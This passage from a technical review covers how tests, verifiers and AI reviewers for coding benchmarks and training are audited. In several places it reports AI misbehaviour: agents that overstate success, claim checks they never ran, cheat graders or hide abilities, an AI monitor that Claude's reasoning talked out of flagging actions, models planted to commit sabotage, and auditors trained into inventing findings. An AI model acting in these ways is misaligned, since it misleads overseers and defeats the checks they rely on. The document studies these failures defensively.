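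Without the linter and the feedback from these runs, the dummy program, which did nothing useful, passed 18.5% of a task's tests on average. With them it passed 3.7%, and the final deletion then removed those tests. Four models scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the improved tests, and their ranking stayed the same. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to stricter assertions. But tests that are too strict would also lower scores, so the drop alone doesn't show that the new tests were more accurate.

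One of their published example tests loads a small table into DuckDB, a database, asks for the names of people with a value above 150, and checks that the output contains "Bob" and not "Alice". "Bob" is far shorter than the linter's 15-character minimum, so the pipeline apparently kept some tests that break its own rule. A program that always printed "Bob" would also pass. The dummy check can't catch this weakness because an ordinary dummy wouldn't print "Bob".

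Yang and colleagues try to prevent over-strict tests mainly by letting the solver run the original program on any input, so it can discover whatever the tests require. They first tried to separate meaningful behaviour from accidents of implementation, but after several rounds of labelling they found the distinction too subjective and decided to treat the original program as the complete specification. The drawback is that any repeatable bug in the original becomes a requirement. When they audited all 200 tasks, they found no test that used an undocumented option. In five tasks the output could plausibly depend on details such as rounding, but they found no assertions about those details.

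A solution counts only if it passes every test, and the median task has 770 tests. None of the nine models in the original study solved a task completely, and the best passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a critique of the benchmark, concludes that it is. The original program passes all the tests, so the reference check proves that a passing solution exists. But a solver has to discover the program's behaviour first, and the check doesn't establish whether it could find every tested behaviour in the six hours allowed.

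The company Vetto audited the released tasks and then built 50 of its own on the same plan. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* names four areas where the original checks fell short: duplicate tests, the quality of the environment, openings for cheating, and fairness. Two copies of a sound test both pass on the reference program and fail on the dummy, so neither check removes them. If the reward is the share of tests passed, every extra copy gives more weight to the same behaviour, and a solver could get most of the reward from one shallow feature. Vetto therefore merges tests that repeat one another. It also has agents search each task for exploits, and people make the final decision on accepting it.

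### Near-misses and harmless variations

A program that does nothing is easy to reject. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used harder cases to audit the official verifiers of several agent benchmarks. The benchmarks' makers supplied these verifiers, so the results don't measure how often models write bad ones.

Where a benchmark came with a reference solution, the researchers made two kinds of variation on it. The verifier must reject near-misses, which lack one step or have one value slightly off. It must accept equivalents, which add something harmless, such as an extra look-up that changes no data. On two benchmarks, the researchers also tested the variations by deleting one check at a time from the verifier. If no verdict changed, the variations were too weak to show whether that check worked.

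| Benchmark | Tasks examined | Defects confirmed by running a solution |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 146 | 33 tasks accept a near-miss; on 24 others, doing nothing passes the database check |
| DeepSWE (software changes) | 106 | 36 tasks give full marks to the reference with one block of changes removed |
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 tasks accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one |
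| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command line) | 33 | 6 tasks accept a defective output |
| TB-Science 0.1 (research tasks) | 39 | 3 tasks accept a defective output |

The counts for the last two benchmarks leave out tasks whose reference solution didn't pass in the researchers' own environment, including half of the tasks in Terminal-Bench. A sixth benchmark, MCP-Atlas, uses a model as its verifier. On 72 of its 500 tasks, that model gave different verdicts on identical input.

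Some verifiers had large gaps. On 23 tasks in τ²-bench, an agent that did nothing received full marks, because the correct response changed no records and the verifier checked only the records. One verifier in Agents' Last Exam compared five totals from a set of transactions but did not check which customer each transaction belonged to, so a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer" got full marks.

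When a program that looks wrong passes a test, the program may be correct rather than the test weak. On Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, 90 of the 279 shortened or damaged solutions passed the official tests. Zhang and colleagues checked these by hand and found that 75 still met every requirement. Some had lost only a line that printed a message. The DeepSWE count may also include some harmless removals. Zhang and colleagues assume that removing a block of changes always leaves the solution incomplete, but when they removed single lines, 50 tasks still gave full marks, and in at least 18 of those the removed line was only a comment or documentation.

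The choice of wrong programs also affects what an audit finds. On SWE-bench Verified, the researchers removed one line from each reference fix where they could. In 138 of 140 tasks, the tests rejected both the damaged fix and an empty one every time, and in the other two the verdicts varied between runs. Yu and colleagues instead used changes written by real agents and found gaps in about half of the benchmark's tasks. Removing a line from a short fix probably breaks it completely, whereas an agent's mistake may affect only an unusual input. Labs that have records of real attempts should therefore use them alongside artificial mutants.

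### Runs that do something extra

Deleting a line or a step can show that a test overlooks missing work, but not that it overlooks unwanted work. Abrich looked for both faults in the verifiers of AppWorld and WorkArena, a benchmark of browser tasks in the business software ServiceNow. Each mutant was a correct run with one edit, and a separate check of the saved data showed what the edit had done.

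| Edit | Benchmark | Runs | Failed | Passed, not a confirmed error | Confirmed false accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work missing or wrong | AppWorld | 168 | 168 | 0 | 0 |
| Work missing or wrong | WorkArena | 93 | 84 | 9 | 0 |
| Something extra | AppWorld | 48 | 9 | 33 | 6 |
| Something extra | WorkArena | 36 | 0 | 0 | 36 |

Every confirmed error was an unrequested change. In AppWorld, the six errors were duplicate payment requests and songs the agent had added to a queue twice. Another 33 runs repeated an action and passed, but Abrich didn't count them because the repeat caused no additional recorded change. Without the separate check, Abrich would have reported 39 false accepts instead of six.

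As a safeguard, WorkArena had a script on the page that set a flag when an agent changed a field outside the task, but the flag was lost when submitting the form loaded a new page. Checking after every entry caught some of the extra changes but still passed all eight runs whose last entry was in a text field or a link to another record. A version of the verifier that stored the flag outside the page fixed the problem.

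Abrich read the verifiers' code before choosing the edits, so these counts aren't estimates of how common such errors are. The study is better evidence for the method of reading the code to guess where a check might fail, then running the check to see whether it does.

### Generated verifiers that reject the reference solution

The official verifiers in these audits mostly erred by accepting too much, but verifiers that models write without seeing a solution tend to reject too much. Veritas is a tool for creating verifiers for tasks that have none. In its main experiments, the model GLM-5.2 wrote them using only the task description and the starting environment. On the 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, these verifiers rejected 97% of the attempts that did nothing and 89% of the damaged solutions that the official tests had also rejected, but they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Seven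 general-purpose coding agents using the same model wrote verifiers that accepted even fewer, between 30% and 42%. Missing verdicts counted as errors, which explains part of the other agents' results but little of Veritas's.

Running the reference solution would have exposed more than half of these verifiers. But tasks collected from ordinary work often have no reference solution. A pipeline can still easily check for the crudest false accepts, because it can always create an attempt that does nothing. Veritas did this, and asked the model to try again if such an attempt passed. It had no similar check for false rejects, only written advice to keep each comparison as loose as possible. A lab in the same position could pay people to solve a sample of the tasks, which would at least show how often its verifiers reject correct work.

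Another option is to construct inputs with known answers. In one TB-Science task, an agent must write a program that locates damage on a plate from ultrasonic signals. One coding agent's verifier checked little more than whether the program returned a point on the plate, so it passed a placeholder that always returned the centre. The verifier from Veritas altered the signals to imitate damage at three chosen points and required each answer to be within 3 cm of the correct point. The placeholder failed and the reference solution passed.

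### What engineers at Meta see after the filters

Meta has published the most detailed record of people reviewing generated tests after automatic checks. The tests are meant to catch future mistakes in Meta's apps, not to grade a model. The reviewers were professional engineers, who could generally assume the existing code was right.

*Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) describes TestGen-LLM, which adds tests to those that engineers have already written. A new test must build, pass five times in a row and run at least one line of code that the existing tests miss. About 4% of attempts produced such a test. Engineers accepted 73% of the recommended tests across the deployments. In one round for Instagram, they accepted 36 of 42. In a later round for Facebook, for which they had no special preparation, they accepted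 144 of 280, or 69% of those they decided on.

Coverage is a weak filter. Engineers rejected two tests that had no assertions, one of which included a note from the model to add an assertion later. Both tests would have passed on a dummy or mutant program, so automatically running them against one could have saved the engineers from reading them.

The next system, ACH, judged tests by whether they caught mutants, which are versions of the code with a planted bug, instead of by whether they added coverage. In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B plant bugs that could violate users' privacy and that no existing test caught. The model then wrote tests that passed on the original code and failed on the mutant. The system produced 571 tests from 10,795 classes of Android code. TestGen-LLM would have discarded 277 of them because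 they added no line coverage.

Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 140, again 73%. They accepted 50 of 91 at WhatsApp and 90 of 100 at Messenger, and Foster and colleagues suspect that a difference in culture explains the gap. The six WhatsApp engineers started with 12 tests each, the number they had said they could reasonably review, and several asked for more when they finished.

A test that engineers accept isn't necessarily correct. They accepted 73% of the tests but considered only 36% relevant to privacy, which was the purpose of the exercise. They accepted many others because those tests covered an awkward case or added coverage. That is sensible for a company's own code, where an extra test does little harm. But tests used as a reward must check only what the task asks for, so a lab can't infer much from the acceptance rate about how many of its tests would be fit for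 training.

ACH also avoids the common objection that people waste time on equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original program. The model produced many of these. In 93 of the 381 mutants that the researchers read, it had only added a comment, such as one announcing a missing check, and left the code unchanged. But engineers see a mutant only as an example of what a test catches, and a mutant that makes a test fail must behave differently from the original. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) makes the same point. In an initial trial with 30 tests, engineers said that these examples were very helpful for understanding the tests. Nobody measured whether the examples helped them find flaws, but a lab could easily attach one to every test it sends for review.

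The newest system, described in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026), reverses the usual filter by looking for tests that pass on the existing code and fail on a change an engineer has just proposed. The failure may reveal a bug, but the engineer may have intended the new behavior, or the test may be wrong. Of 22,126 generated tests, 231 passed on the old code and failed on the new.

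Models and fixed rules then assessed the failures, which reduced the amount people had to review by about 70%. More than 98% of the cases that the models scored lowest were false alarms. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that a rule that dismissed every case would have had a similar rate, because nearly all the cases were false alarms. They believe the filter lost no real bugs.

From September to October 2025, 41 engineers received short messages about suspicious failures. Each message described what had changed, for example that an expression used to be true and was now false, and asked whether the engineer expected this. The engineers didn't have to read a test first. Eight of the failures were real bugs, four of them serious. Dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes at most.

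| System | What a test must do before a person sees the result | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| TestGen-LLM | Build, pass five times and cover a new line | Accepted 73% |
| ACH | Build, pass consistently and fail on a mutant that other tests miss | Accepted 140 of 191 |
| Just-in-time tests | Pass on the old code, fail on the new and look like a real bug | Confirmed 8 bugs in 41 cases |

Meta (2026) advertises the just-in-time tests as needing no code review. They can do without it because each test is used for one decision and then discarded, while a test used as a reward may grade thousands of attempts. A lab could still ask its reviewers a similar question. Like TiCoder, it could pick an input on which candidate programs disagree, then ask which output the task requires. Reviewers at a lab would need longer to answer than Meta's engineers, who already knew what they had meant to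 change.

### What a run cannot show

All these checks compare a test with a program, so they can't detect a mistake that the test and the reference solution share. If the reference version of `ratio` drops the fraction, then `assert ratio(7, 2) == 3` passes on the reference, fails on a dummy and catches many mutants. Running the test against several independent solutions makes such a mistake more likely to be noticed.

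Running programs against a test reveals a missing input only if someone tries a wrong program that the input would catch. For `assert ratio(8, 2) == 4`, one obvious mutant replaces ordinary division with whole-number division. It passes, which shows the reviewer that the test needs an input whose result isn't a whole number. But most mutants are small changes to existing code. Few such changes would make a fast contest program as slow as the ones TACO's tests accepted, so someone has to write the slow program deliberately. And if the reference solution ignores a requirement altogether, it contains no code for that requirement that a mutant could change.

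The hardest flaw to detect by running programs is a test requirement that the task never stated. The SWE-bench test that imports `get_annotation` passes on the developers' fix and fails on the code before it, as a sound test would. Only a correct solution with a different function name would expose the problem. Even then, the run shows only that the solution fails the test, so a person has to check the bug report to decide which is at fault.

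## AI reviewers and the people who check their findings

A second language model can do much of this work. It can write an unusual but correct solution that an over-strict test rejects, then check whether the bug report mentions the detail being tested. But it can get either step wrong, so a person still has to check its findings.

### How an AI reviewer examines a test

Suppose the AI reviewer gets the division task and the low-coverage test `assert abs(ratio(8, 2) - 4) <= 0.001`. The test has no case with a fractional result, which may be a flaw, so the reviewer writes a version of `ratio` that drops the fractional part and runs the test on it. The wrong program passes. The report contains the possible flaw, the wrong program and the result of the run. For an over-strict test, the report would contain a correct program that fails the test.

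Such a report gives the person checking it a counterexample, which people often don't search for when a test looks right. They then only have to decide whether the task allows the program. This is easy for `ratio`, because the description states the permitted error, but can be hard when a description is vague.

### CriticGPT

OpenAI tested an early form of this idea on programs rather than tests. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to comment on Python code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert bugs into the code so that each bug would have a known description. In one example, the original function returned `n` separate lists, and the altered one returned `[[]] * n`, which repeats the same list `n` times, so a change to one list appears in all of them. The researchers gave the contractors access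 to a critic model and asked them to keep only bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts.

Contractors themselves also reviewed altered programs. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per program. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, even though the way the bugs were chosen put the models at a disadvantage. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that the contractors made fewer comments. Many contractors also did not know particular Python libraries.

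The models invented problems too, and longer critiques contained more real bugs and more invented ones. The researchers could choose the balance. They generated 28 samples for each program and picked the critique with the highest value of

score + *m* × number of highlighted passages

The score came from a model trained to predict the contractors' ratings. Raising *m* favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false alarms.

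In another experiment, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit, delete or add to them. These human-AI teams caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent problems. The contractors improved the reviews mainly by deleting comments, and they seldom added any. But every program in the two evaluation sets had a known bug, so the results give little evidence of how often a critic objects to sound code, which matters more for a lab whose tests are mostly sound.

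Models have improved a great deal since then. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found that the share of errors AI reviewers caught in policy-evaluation papers rose from around 30% to 99% in eighteen months. They measured false alarms with a different model, so the 99% and the false-alarm results don't describe a single reviewer. Errors in a paper may also be easier to recognise than a missing check in a test.

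### Current models on plausible but wrong code

The results are much weaker for the 90 Django changes whose labels Shen and colleagues rechecked. After the recheck, 55 of the changes were labeled wrong and 35 correct. Three Claude models reviewed each change at three levels of effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers had the bug report and the code, and could write and run their own tests. They had no internet access and couldn't see the official fix or the tests behind the labels.

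| Model | Effort | Wrong changes rejected (of 55) | Correct changes rejected (of 35) | Average cost (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 18 (33%) | 2 | 4.4 |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 29 (53%) | 2 | 9.5 |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 30 (55%) | 2 | 12.0 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 19 (35%) | 2 | 2.3 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 22 (40%) | 3 | 2.7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 28 (51%) | 3 | 4.7 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 12 (22%) | 2 | 0.2 |
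| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 20 (36%) | 7 | 0.4 |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 27 (49%) | 4 | 0.8 |

Only the Opus part was preregistered. As predicted, Opus caught more at high effort than at low, and medium effort was nearly as good as high. Medium was also predicted to cost at least 30% less than high, but it cost only 20% less. The smaller models gained more than Opus did from going from medium to high effort. Haiku at high effort came close to Opus at medium for about 8% of the cost, but 90 changes are too few to show that they are equally good.

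No setting caught much more than half of the wrong changes. About one in six Django changes that pass SWE-bench's tests fails the stronger tests. If Opus at medium effort reviewed a set of changes with that failure rate, the share of accepted changes that are correct would rise from 83% to 91%.

These figures may understate how well the reviewers did. At medium effort, Opus accepted 17 of the 32 wrong changes that may have broken no stated requirement, but only one of the six that broke a clear one. However, another copy of Opus had sorted the changes into these groups, and it may have read the reports the same way the reviewer did.

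Across all nine settings, the reviewers accepted wrong changes 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews their feedback described the defect that the stronger test checks for. A lab that stores only the verdict would lose these findings. It could recover some of them by showing people the comments on accepted items, though that would also give people more to read.

The 27 false alarms show that a reviewer can demonstrate what a program does without showing that the bug report asked for anything else. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a change, 216 included a concrete input and output, or a command and its result, so at least 11 of the false alarms must have included such evidence. In 18 of the 27, the reviewer described a real defect that the official fix shares.

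Models also assigned these reasons, and no human checked them. Two of the three researchers belong to a project that uses this kind of AI review. The study covers only one Python project, and it looks at programs rather than tests. But a test reviewer has to answer much the same question of whether the task requires a particular behaviour.

### Auditing the software around a test

A sound test is useless if the software it runs in is broken. In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) had AI agents set up 200 real applications, such as radiology and accounting programs, for more than 10,000 tasks. The agent that built each environment often declared it finished too early. It used placeholder data, left the program on a setup screen, or claimed to have checked things it hadn't.

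The researchers therefore added a second agent to audit the first agent's work. The first agent had to supply screenshots, logs and data files, and the second compared them with a quality checklist and sent back a list of problems. Both agents then repeated the process. A screenshot of a crashed program is strong evidence of a failure, whatever the first agent wrote about it. But if the second agent sees only what the first supplies, it could still miss a problem on a screen that the first agent didn't capture.

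Auditing finished attempts also helped. Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate on the hardest tasks rose from 11.5% to 14.0% when a separate model reviewed each attempt and told the agent what was left to do. This gain reflects better attempts, so it isn't evidence that auditing improved the environments.

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) divides the checking of generated websites between fixed rules and model-based reviewers. Rules can check whether every link leads somewhere and whether a form matches the database. Other checks look for invalid content, contradictions between pages and impossible tasks. The 500 raw websites averaged 12.4 defects each. Impossible tasks were among the rarer defects but the most likely to block an agent. Checking and repair raised the share of feasible tasks from 48.6% to 94.8%.

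The repair process continued until each task had a sequence of actions that met its success condition. This check, like running a test on a reference solution, can't reveal a success condition that is too easy to meet.

The system combined its reviewers' confidence in a defect by taking a weighted average over the reviewers that had reported it. If one reviewer reports a defect with a confidence of 0.9, the result is 0.9, even if others examined the same page and found nothing. If a second reviewer with equal weight also reports it with a confidence of 0.5, the result falls to 0.7, so an extra report can make a defect look less certain. A lab that ranks defects for people to check would do better to also count it as evidence when a relevant reviewer reports nothing.

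### When a reviewer repeats what it was told

Gym-Anything's auditor had evidence to compare with the builder's claims. An auditor without such evidence may accept the claims as true. Klain (2026), in *Confidently Incorrect*, describes an example from an Anthropic incident report. An AI monitor flagged about 50% of Claude's actions when it saw only the actions and their results, but about 1% when it saw the actions with Claude's reasoning. The reasoning had convinced the monitor that the environment was a simulation.

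METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had similar trouble when it used AI to read about 1,300 transcripts from an incident involving OpenAI's agents. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) quotes METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reviewing.

An auditor can also repeat other reviewers' alarms. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), a model had to decide whether any agent in a chain was responsible for a defect, and was told that there might not be one. With chains of Claude models, it blamed an agent in 62.6% of the defect-free cases where an agent had raised a false alarm, but in only 40.4% of the cases with a real defect. It hardly ever blamed an agent unless one of them had raised an alarm.

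When an AI reviewer checks a test, it is safer to show it the task, the test and the run results before the author's explanation. It is also safer for a second AI reviewer to examine this material before seeing the first reviewer's report. Otherwise, the second reviewer may only appear to confirm the finding.

### Several models, few independent votes

Even reviewers that never see each other's reports can make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, a model had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer from 100 people counted as correct. If *φ* is the average correlation between two models' errors, then *k* models are worth

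*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. By the same formula, three such models are worth about 1.7 votes, and no number of them is worth more than 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but they would almost always have been right if their errors were independent. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Gupta and Joshi cite another method that beat majority voting on most benchmarks, so better ways of combining votes may still help somewhat.

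Kohli's task has no code to run, and people often disagree about what its sentences imply. Models that run programs might make more varied mistakes, or at least discover some of them. But a dispute over what a vague task requires is much like a dispute over what a sentence implies, so the result probably applies to vague tasks too.

Models from two different companies can also agree and be wrong. *BAITBENCH* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to decide whether agents had cheated on machine-learning tasks, and the two agreed on 93.6% of runs. People then labelled 31 cases. Of the 23 clear-cut labels on cases where the models agreed, 18 matched the models' verdict. The error rate over all runs is probably much lower, because most of these cases were chosen to be hard.

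A reviewer from the same model family as the test's author seems likely to share more of its misreadings. Gemini assumed that `.5s` was a valid subtitle time when it wrote a test for youtube-dl, and another copy of Gemini might well assume the same when reviewing it. The Django study offers some indirect evidence. Opus at medium effort caught 29 wrong changes and Haiku at high effort caught 27, with 22 in common, so together they caught 34. Two independent reviewers with those rates would have had about 14 in common and caught about 42 together.

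The correlation between their errors comes to about 0.57, near the top of the range that Kohli found for pairs of models. This doesn't prove that model family is the cause, because some changes are hard for any reviewer and Shen and colleagues didn't test a model from another company.

The evidence on what reviewers see may be more useful to a lab than the evidence on model families. Gym-Anything used Claude models as both builder and auditor, but gave the auditor screenshots to check. In the Anthropic incident, hiding the reasoning raised the share of flagged actions from 1% to 50% with the same model. A second reviewer with different evidence, such as a solution it wrote before reading the test, could therefore add more than a third or fourth model reading the same text.

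Disagreement between model-based verifiers is still worth recording. Gupta and Joshi report that the answers such verifiers disagreed on were mostly wrong, because the verifiers tend to accept wrong answers. A lab could send those answers to a person first and check a random sample of the answers the verifiers agreed on.

### How false alarms fill the queue

People have to read whatever the AI reviewer flags, and most of it can be wrong even if the reviewer is accurate. If a share *r* of tests is flawed, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate, then the share of flags that are real is

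*r*·*d* / (*r*·*d* + (1 − *r*)·*f*)

The table applies this to 1,000 tests and a reviewer that catches 98% of flaws and objects to 5% of sound tests.

| Flawed tests | Real findings | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 490 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 (10%) | 98 | 45 | 69% |
| 20 (2%) | 20 | 49 | 29% |

When an AI reviewer first checks a poor collection of tests, most of the flaws it reports are therefore real. As the collection improves, a larger share of its reports are false alarms, and people who have just dismissed several in a row may start to dismiss every report.

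Current models come close to these rates in one related task. Hall and Thompson had AI models read agents' transcripts that people had already labelled for misbehaviour. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking (attempts to cheat the grader) and about 80% of the cases in which an agent hid its abilities. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on the study, says that at scale this means 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

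That ratio depends on how common cheating is. With a detection rate of 98% and a false alarm rate of 5%, it would arise if about 3.3% of transcripts contained cheating. If only 2% did, the same ratio would require a false alarm rate of 3%. Rates of cheating this low are realistic for agents at work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026)oversaw 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of overstated success and of evading oversight in around 2% each. Flaws in tests are often more common, as the audits of SWE-bench and SWE-Gym found, so a larger share of the flaws flagged for human review should be real.

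Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but don't yet seem suitable where people must catch nearly every case. The correction for reviewers' mistakes can account for false alarms in an estimate, but someone repairing individual tests has to read the false alarms to rule them out.

The time needed to dismiss an unfounded claim varies. In the SWE-Bench Pro revision, the unfounded claims about 45 tasks would have taken the engineers about 90 hours if they took as long to check as the others. Findings on narrow questions are quicker to check. According to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), an AI judge for the benchmark PaperBench searches agents' logs for forbidden web addresses and marks the matches for review. A person can confirm a match within seconds, while deciding whether a test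 is too strict may mean reading the whole task.

Training can make false alarms worse. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to find hidden bad behaviour in other models. When the reward depended on how concerning the findings were, the auditor learned to make up alarming ones. A reward for correctly finding planted behaviour also failed, because the auditor learned to state conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations worked better, but the researchers also had to include harmless models, which made up half of the training in their best version. A lab that trains a model to review tests would presumably need to include many sound tests for the same reason.

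### Relying too much on the AI's verdict

People who receive an automated verdict may accept it when it is wrong or overlook what the system missed. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), Spinellis attributes both errors to automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much and check less. His essay draws on research in other fields and includes no experiment with code.

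The second error could be the more serious one for tests, because people who see only flagged tests cannot find the flaws that the AI missed. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 53% of flawed tests, the rate at which Opus caught wrong changes at medium effort. If a person then recognised only 49% of those flaws, the detection rate in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, the two together would remove about 26% of the flawed tests, fewer than either would catch alone. A report with a working counterexample should make the person's decision much easier, but the total cannot exceed 53% if the person sees only flagged tests.

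In one audit, Anthropic researchers tested whether their checks would catch three models that were meant to commit sabotage. The automated auditor caught one on its own. A person found the evidence against the other two by reading some of the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. The auditor's scores helped the person choose what to read, even though its report had missed the problem. Three models are too few to estimate a detection rate.

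One possible remedy is for people to record their own verdict before they see the AI's. OpenAI did this in its SWE-Bench Pro audit, but had no comparison group. The method should reduce the influence of a wrong AI verdict and would show how often people change their minds. But it loses most of the time the AI saves, because the person has to review the whole test first. Unaided readers also miss many flaws, and once they have recorded a verdict of "sound", they may be reluctant to change it.

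Nobody seems to have tested whether the remedy works for reviewers of tests. A suitable experiment would give three groups the same tests, some with planted flaws. One group would work without AI, another would see the AI's report from the start, and the third would see it only after recording a verdict. Some of the reports would need to list flaws that don't exist, and some would need to omit real ones. Researchers could then measure how often each group made the same mistakes as the AI and how many of its correct findings people rejected.

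Until then, a lab could hide the AI's report for a random tenth of the tests and show it for the rest. If reviewers find flaws without the report that they miss with it, they are probably relying on the AI too much. The lab would need to include tests the AI had passed, since people's own reading matters most for those.

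## When the model that writes the tests is itself being rewarded

A lab can also train the model that writes the tests, and the reward used in that training then influences which flaws reviewers have to find. A gamed test earns the model a reward without separating right solutions from wrong ones.

### How gamed tests arise without intent

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for each test its own solution passes and 0 for each test it fails. Its solution is the version of `ratio` that drops the fractional part. The model writes eight tests. Three use numbers that divide evenly, two wrongly expect `ratio(7, 2)` to be 3, and three correctly expect 3.5. The solution fails only the three tests that expect 3.5. Under GRPO, those three each get an advantage of about −1.29 and the other five each get about +0.77, so training discourages the tests that could reveal the bug.

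The model doesn't have to intend this, or even know that its solution is wrong. Training reinforces whatever the highly rewarded tests have in common. If the reward is for tidy code, tidy tests become more common whether or not they check anything. Rewarding reviewers' approval also makes the flaws that reviewers overlook more common. A quick way to compare reward designs is to ask how much reward each would give a test that every program passes.

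### Rewarding the look of a test

An early design, RLSQM, rewards features that a program can recognise without running the test. Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues used it to train Codex, an early OpenAI code model, on methods from 82 C# projects (*Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation*, 2023). A test with a syntax error earns −1. Any other test earns 1 point for each desired property it has, such as containing an assertion, calling the method under test or avoiding repeated assertions.

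If the first two properties count, the Python test `assert ratio(7, 2) is not None` and the wrong assertion `ratio(7, 2) == 3` would each earn 2 out of 2. If the only requirement were to avoid repeated assertions, an empty test would earn full marks.

Some of the models drifted towards empty tests, or towards tests that had the rewarded property at the expense of the others. To limit this, Steenhoek and colleagues first trained the model on good examples and penalised it for moving far from that starting point. They also chose the saved version that did best on all the properties combined. These measures restrain the model, but they don't reduce the reward for an uninformative test.

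In the best version, the share of tests with an assertion rose from 73.4% to 96.5%, and the share that called the right method rose from 72.9% to 90.8%. But the same analysis tool supplied both the training rewards and these scores, so the scores can't show whether the model gamed the rewards. A revised version of the paper (2024) still doesn't measure whether the tests compile, pass or cover more code, and leaves this to future work.

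The rewards also had side effects. Rewarding comments reduced the share of tests with a comment from 15.3% to 5.2%. The model rewarded for calling the right method wrote more tests with assertions than the model rewarded for assertions, probably because such calls often appear inside an assertion.

*RM-RF* (2026) describes a reward model that comes closer to measuring what a test is for. It predicts whether a test will run, increase coverage and catch more mutants. It saves time by not running the test, but a model trained with this reward could learn to write tests that the predictor overrates.

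### Rewarding tests that separate right solutions from wrong ones

CURE, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains one model to write both solutions and tests. Trusted tests first sort the solutions into right and wrong. If there are *W* wrong solutions and *w* of them pass a new test, that test earns

- *W* − *w* if all the correct solutions pass it
- −*w* if any correct solution fails it

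If there are ten wrong solutions, a sound test that catches seven of them earns 7, and a test that every program passes earns 10 − 10 = 0. A test that repeats a mistake found in six of the wrong solutions fails the correct ones, so it earns −6.

CURE compares each test's reward with the rewards of the other tests in its group. If their average is negative, training reinforces an uninformative test even though its reward is zero. This could happen early in training, when many tests are wrong. Before training, only 27.8% of the tests that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote for the benchmark LiveBench were correct.

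A model that writes both solutions and tests could also get more reward by writing lenient tests for its own solutions. CURE prevents this by rewarding solutions only for passing trusted tests, so it needs good tests from the start but no reference solutions.

Wang and colleagues compared CURE with a simpler reward that gives 1 whenever all correct solutions pass, so even an uninformative test gets the full reward. After 100 training steps, wrong solutions passed correct tests 42.2% of the time under the simpler reward and 36.5% under CURE. They passed incorrect tests 14.7% of the time under the simpler reward and 9.1% under CURE. The simpler reward produced more lenient tests, but the difference was modest.

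Full training with CURE raised the share of correct tests on LiveBench from 27.8% to 73.3%. A correct test can still be too easy, so it is more useful to measure how well the tests pick out good programs. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote 16 programs per task, and generated tests were used to choose among them. Accuracy across five benchmarks was on average 5.5 percentage points higher with tests from a 4-billion-parameter model trained with CURE than with GPT-4o-mini's own tests. Training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with rewards based on the small model's tests improved it about as much as training with trusted tests.

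### Rewarding tests that catch another model's mistakes

UTRL uses two models. Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, train one to write tests and the other to write solutions, taking turns. A test is valid if the reference solution passes it. The author's reward for a set of tests is

0.85 × *D* + 0.15 × *V*

where *D* is the share of the solver's eight programs that fail at least one valid test. *V* is the number of valid tests divided by the total number of tests or by 12, whichever is larger.

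Twelve valid tests that every program passes would earn 0.15. Two easy tests copied from the task description would earn 0.15 × 2/12, or 0.025. When Lee and colleagues removed the minimum of 12, the test-writing model ended up writing only two or three basic tests copied from the task, because a small set of easy tests is almost certain to have a high share of valid tests. When they removed *V* altogether, more than half the tests were invalid.

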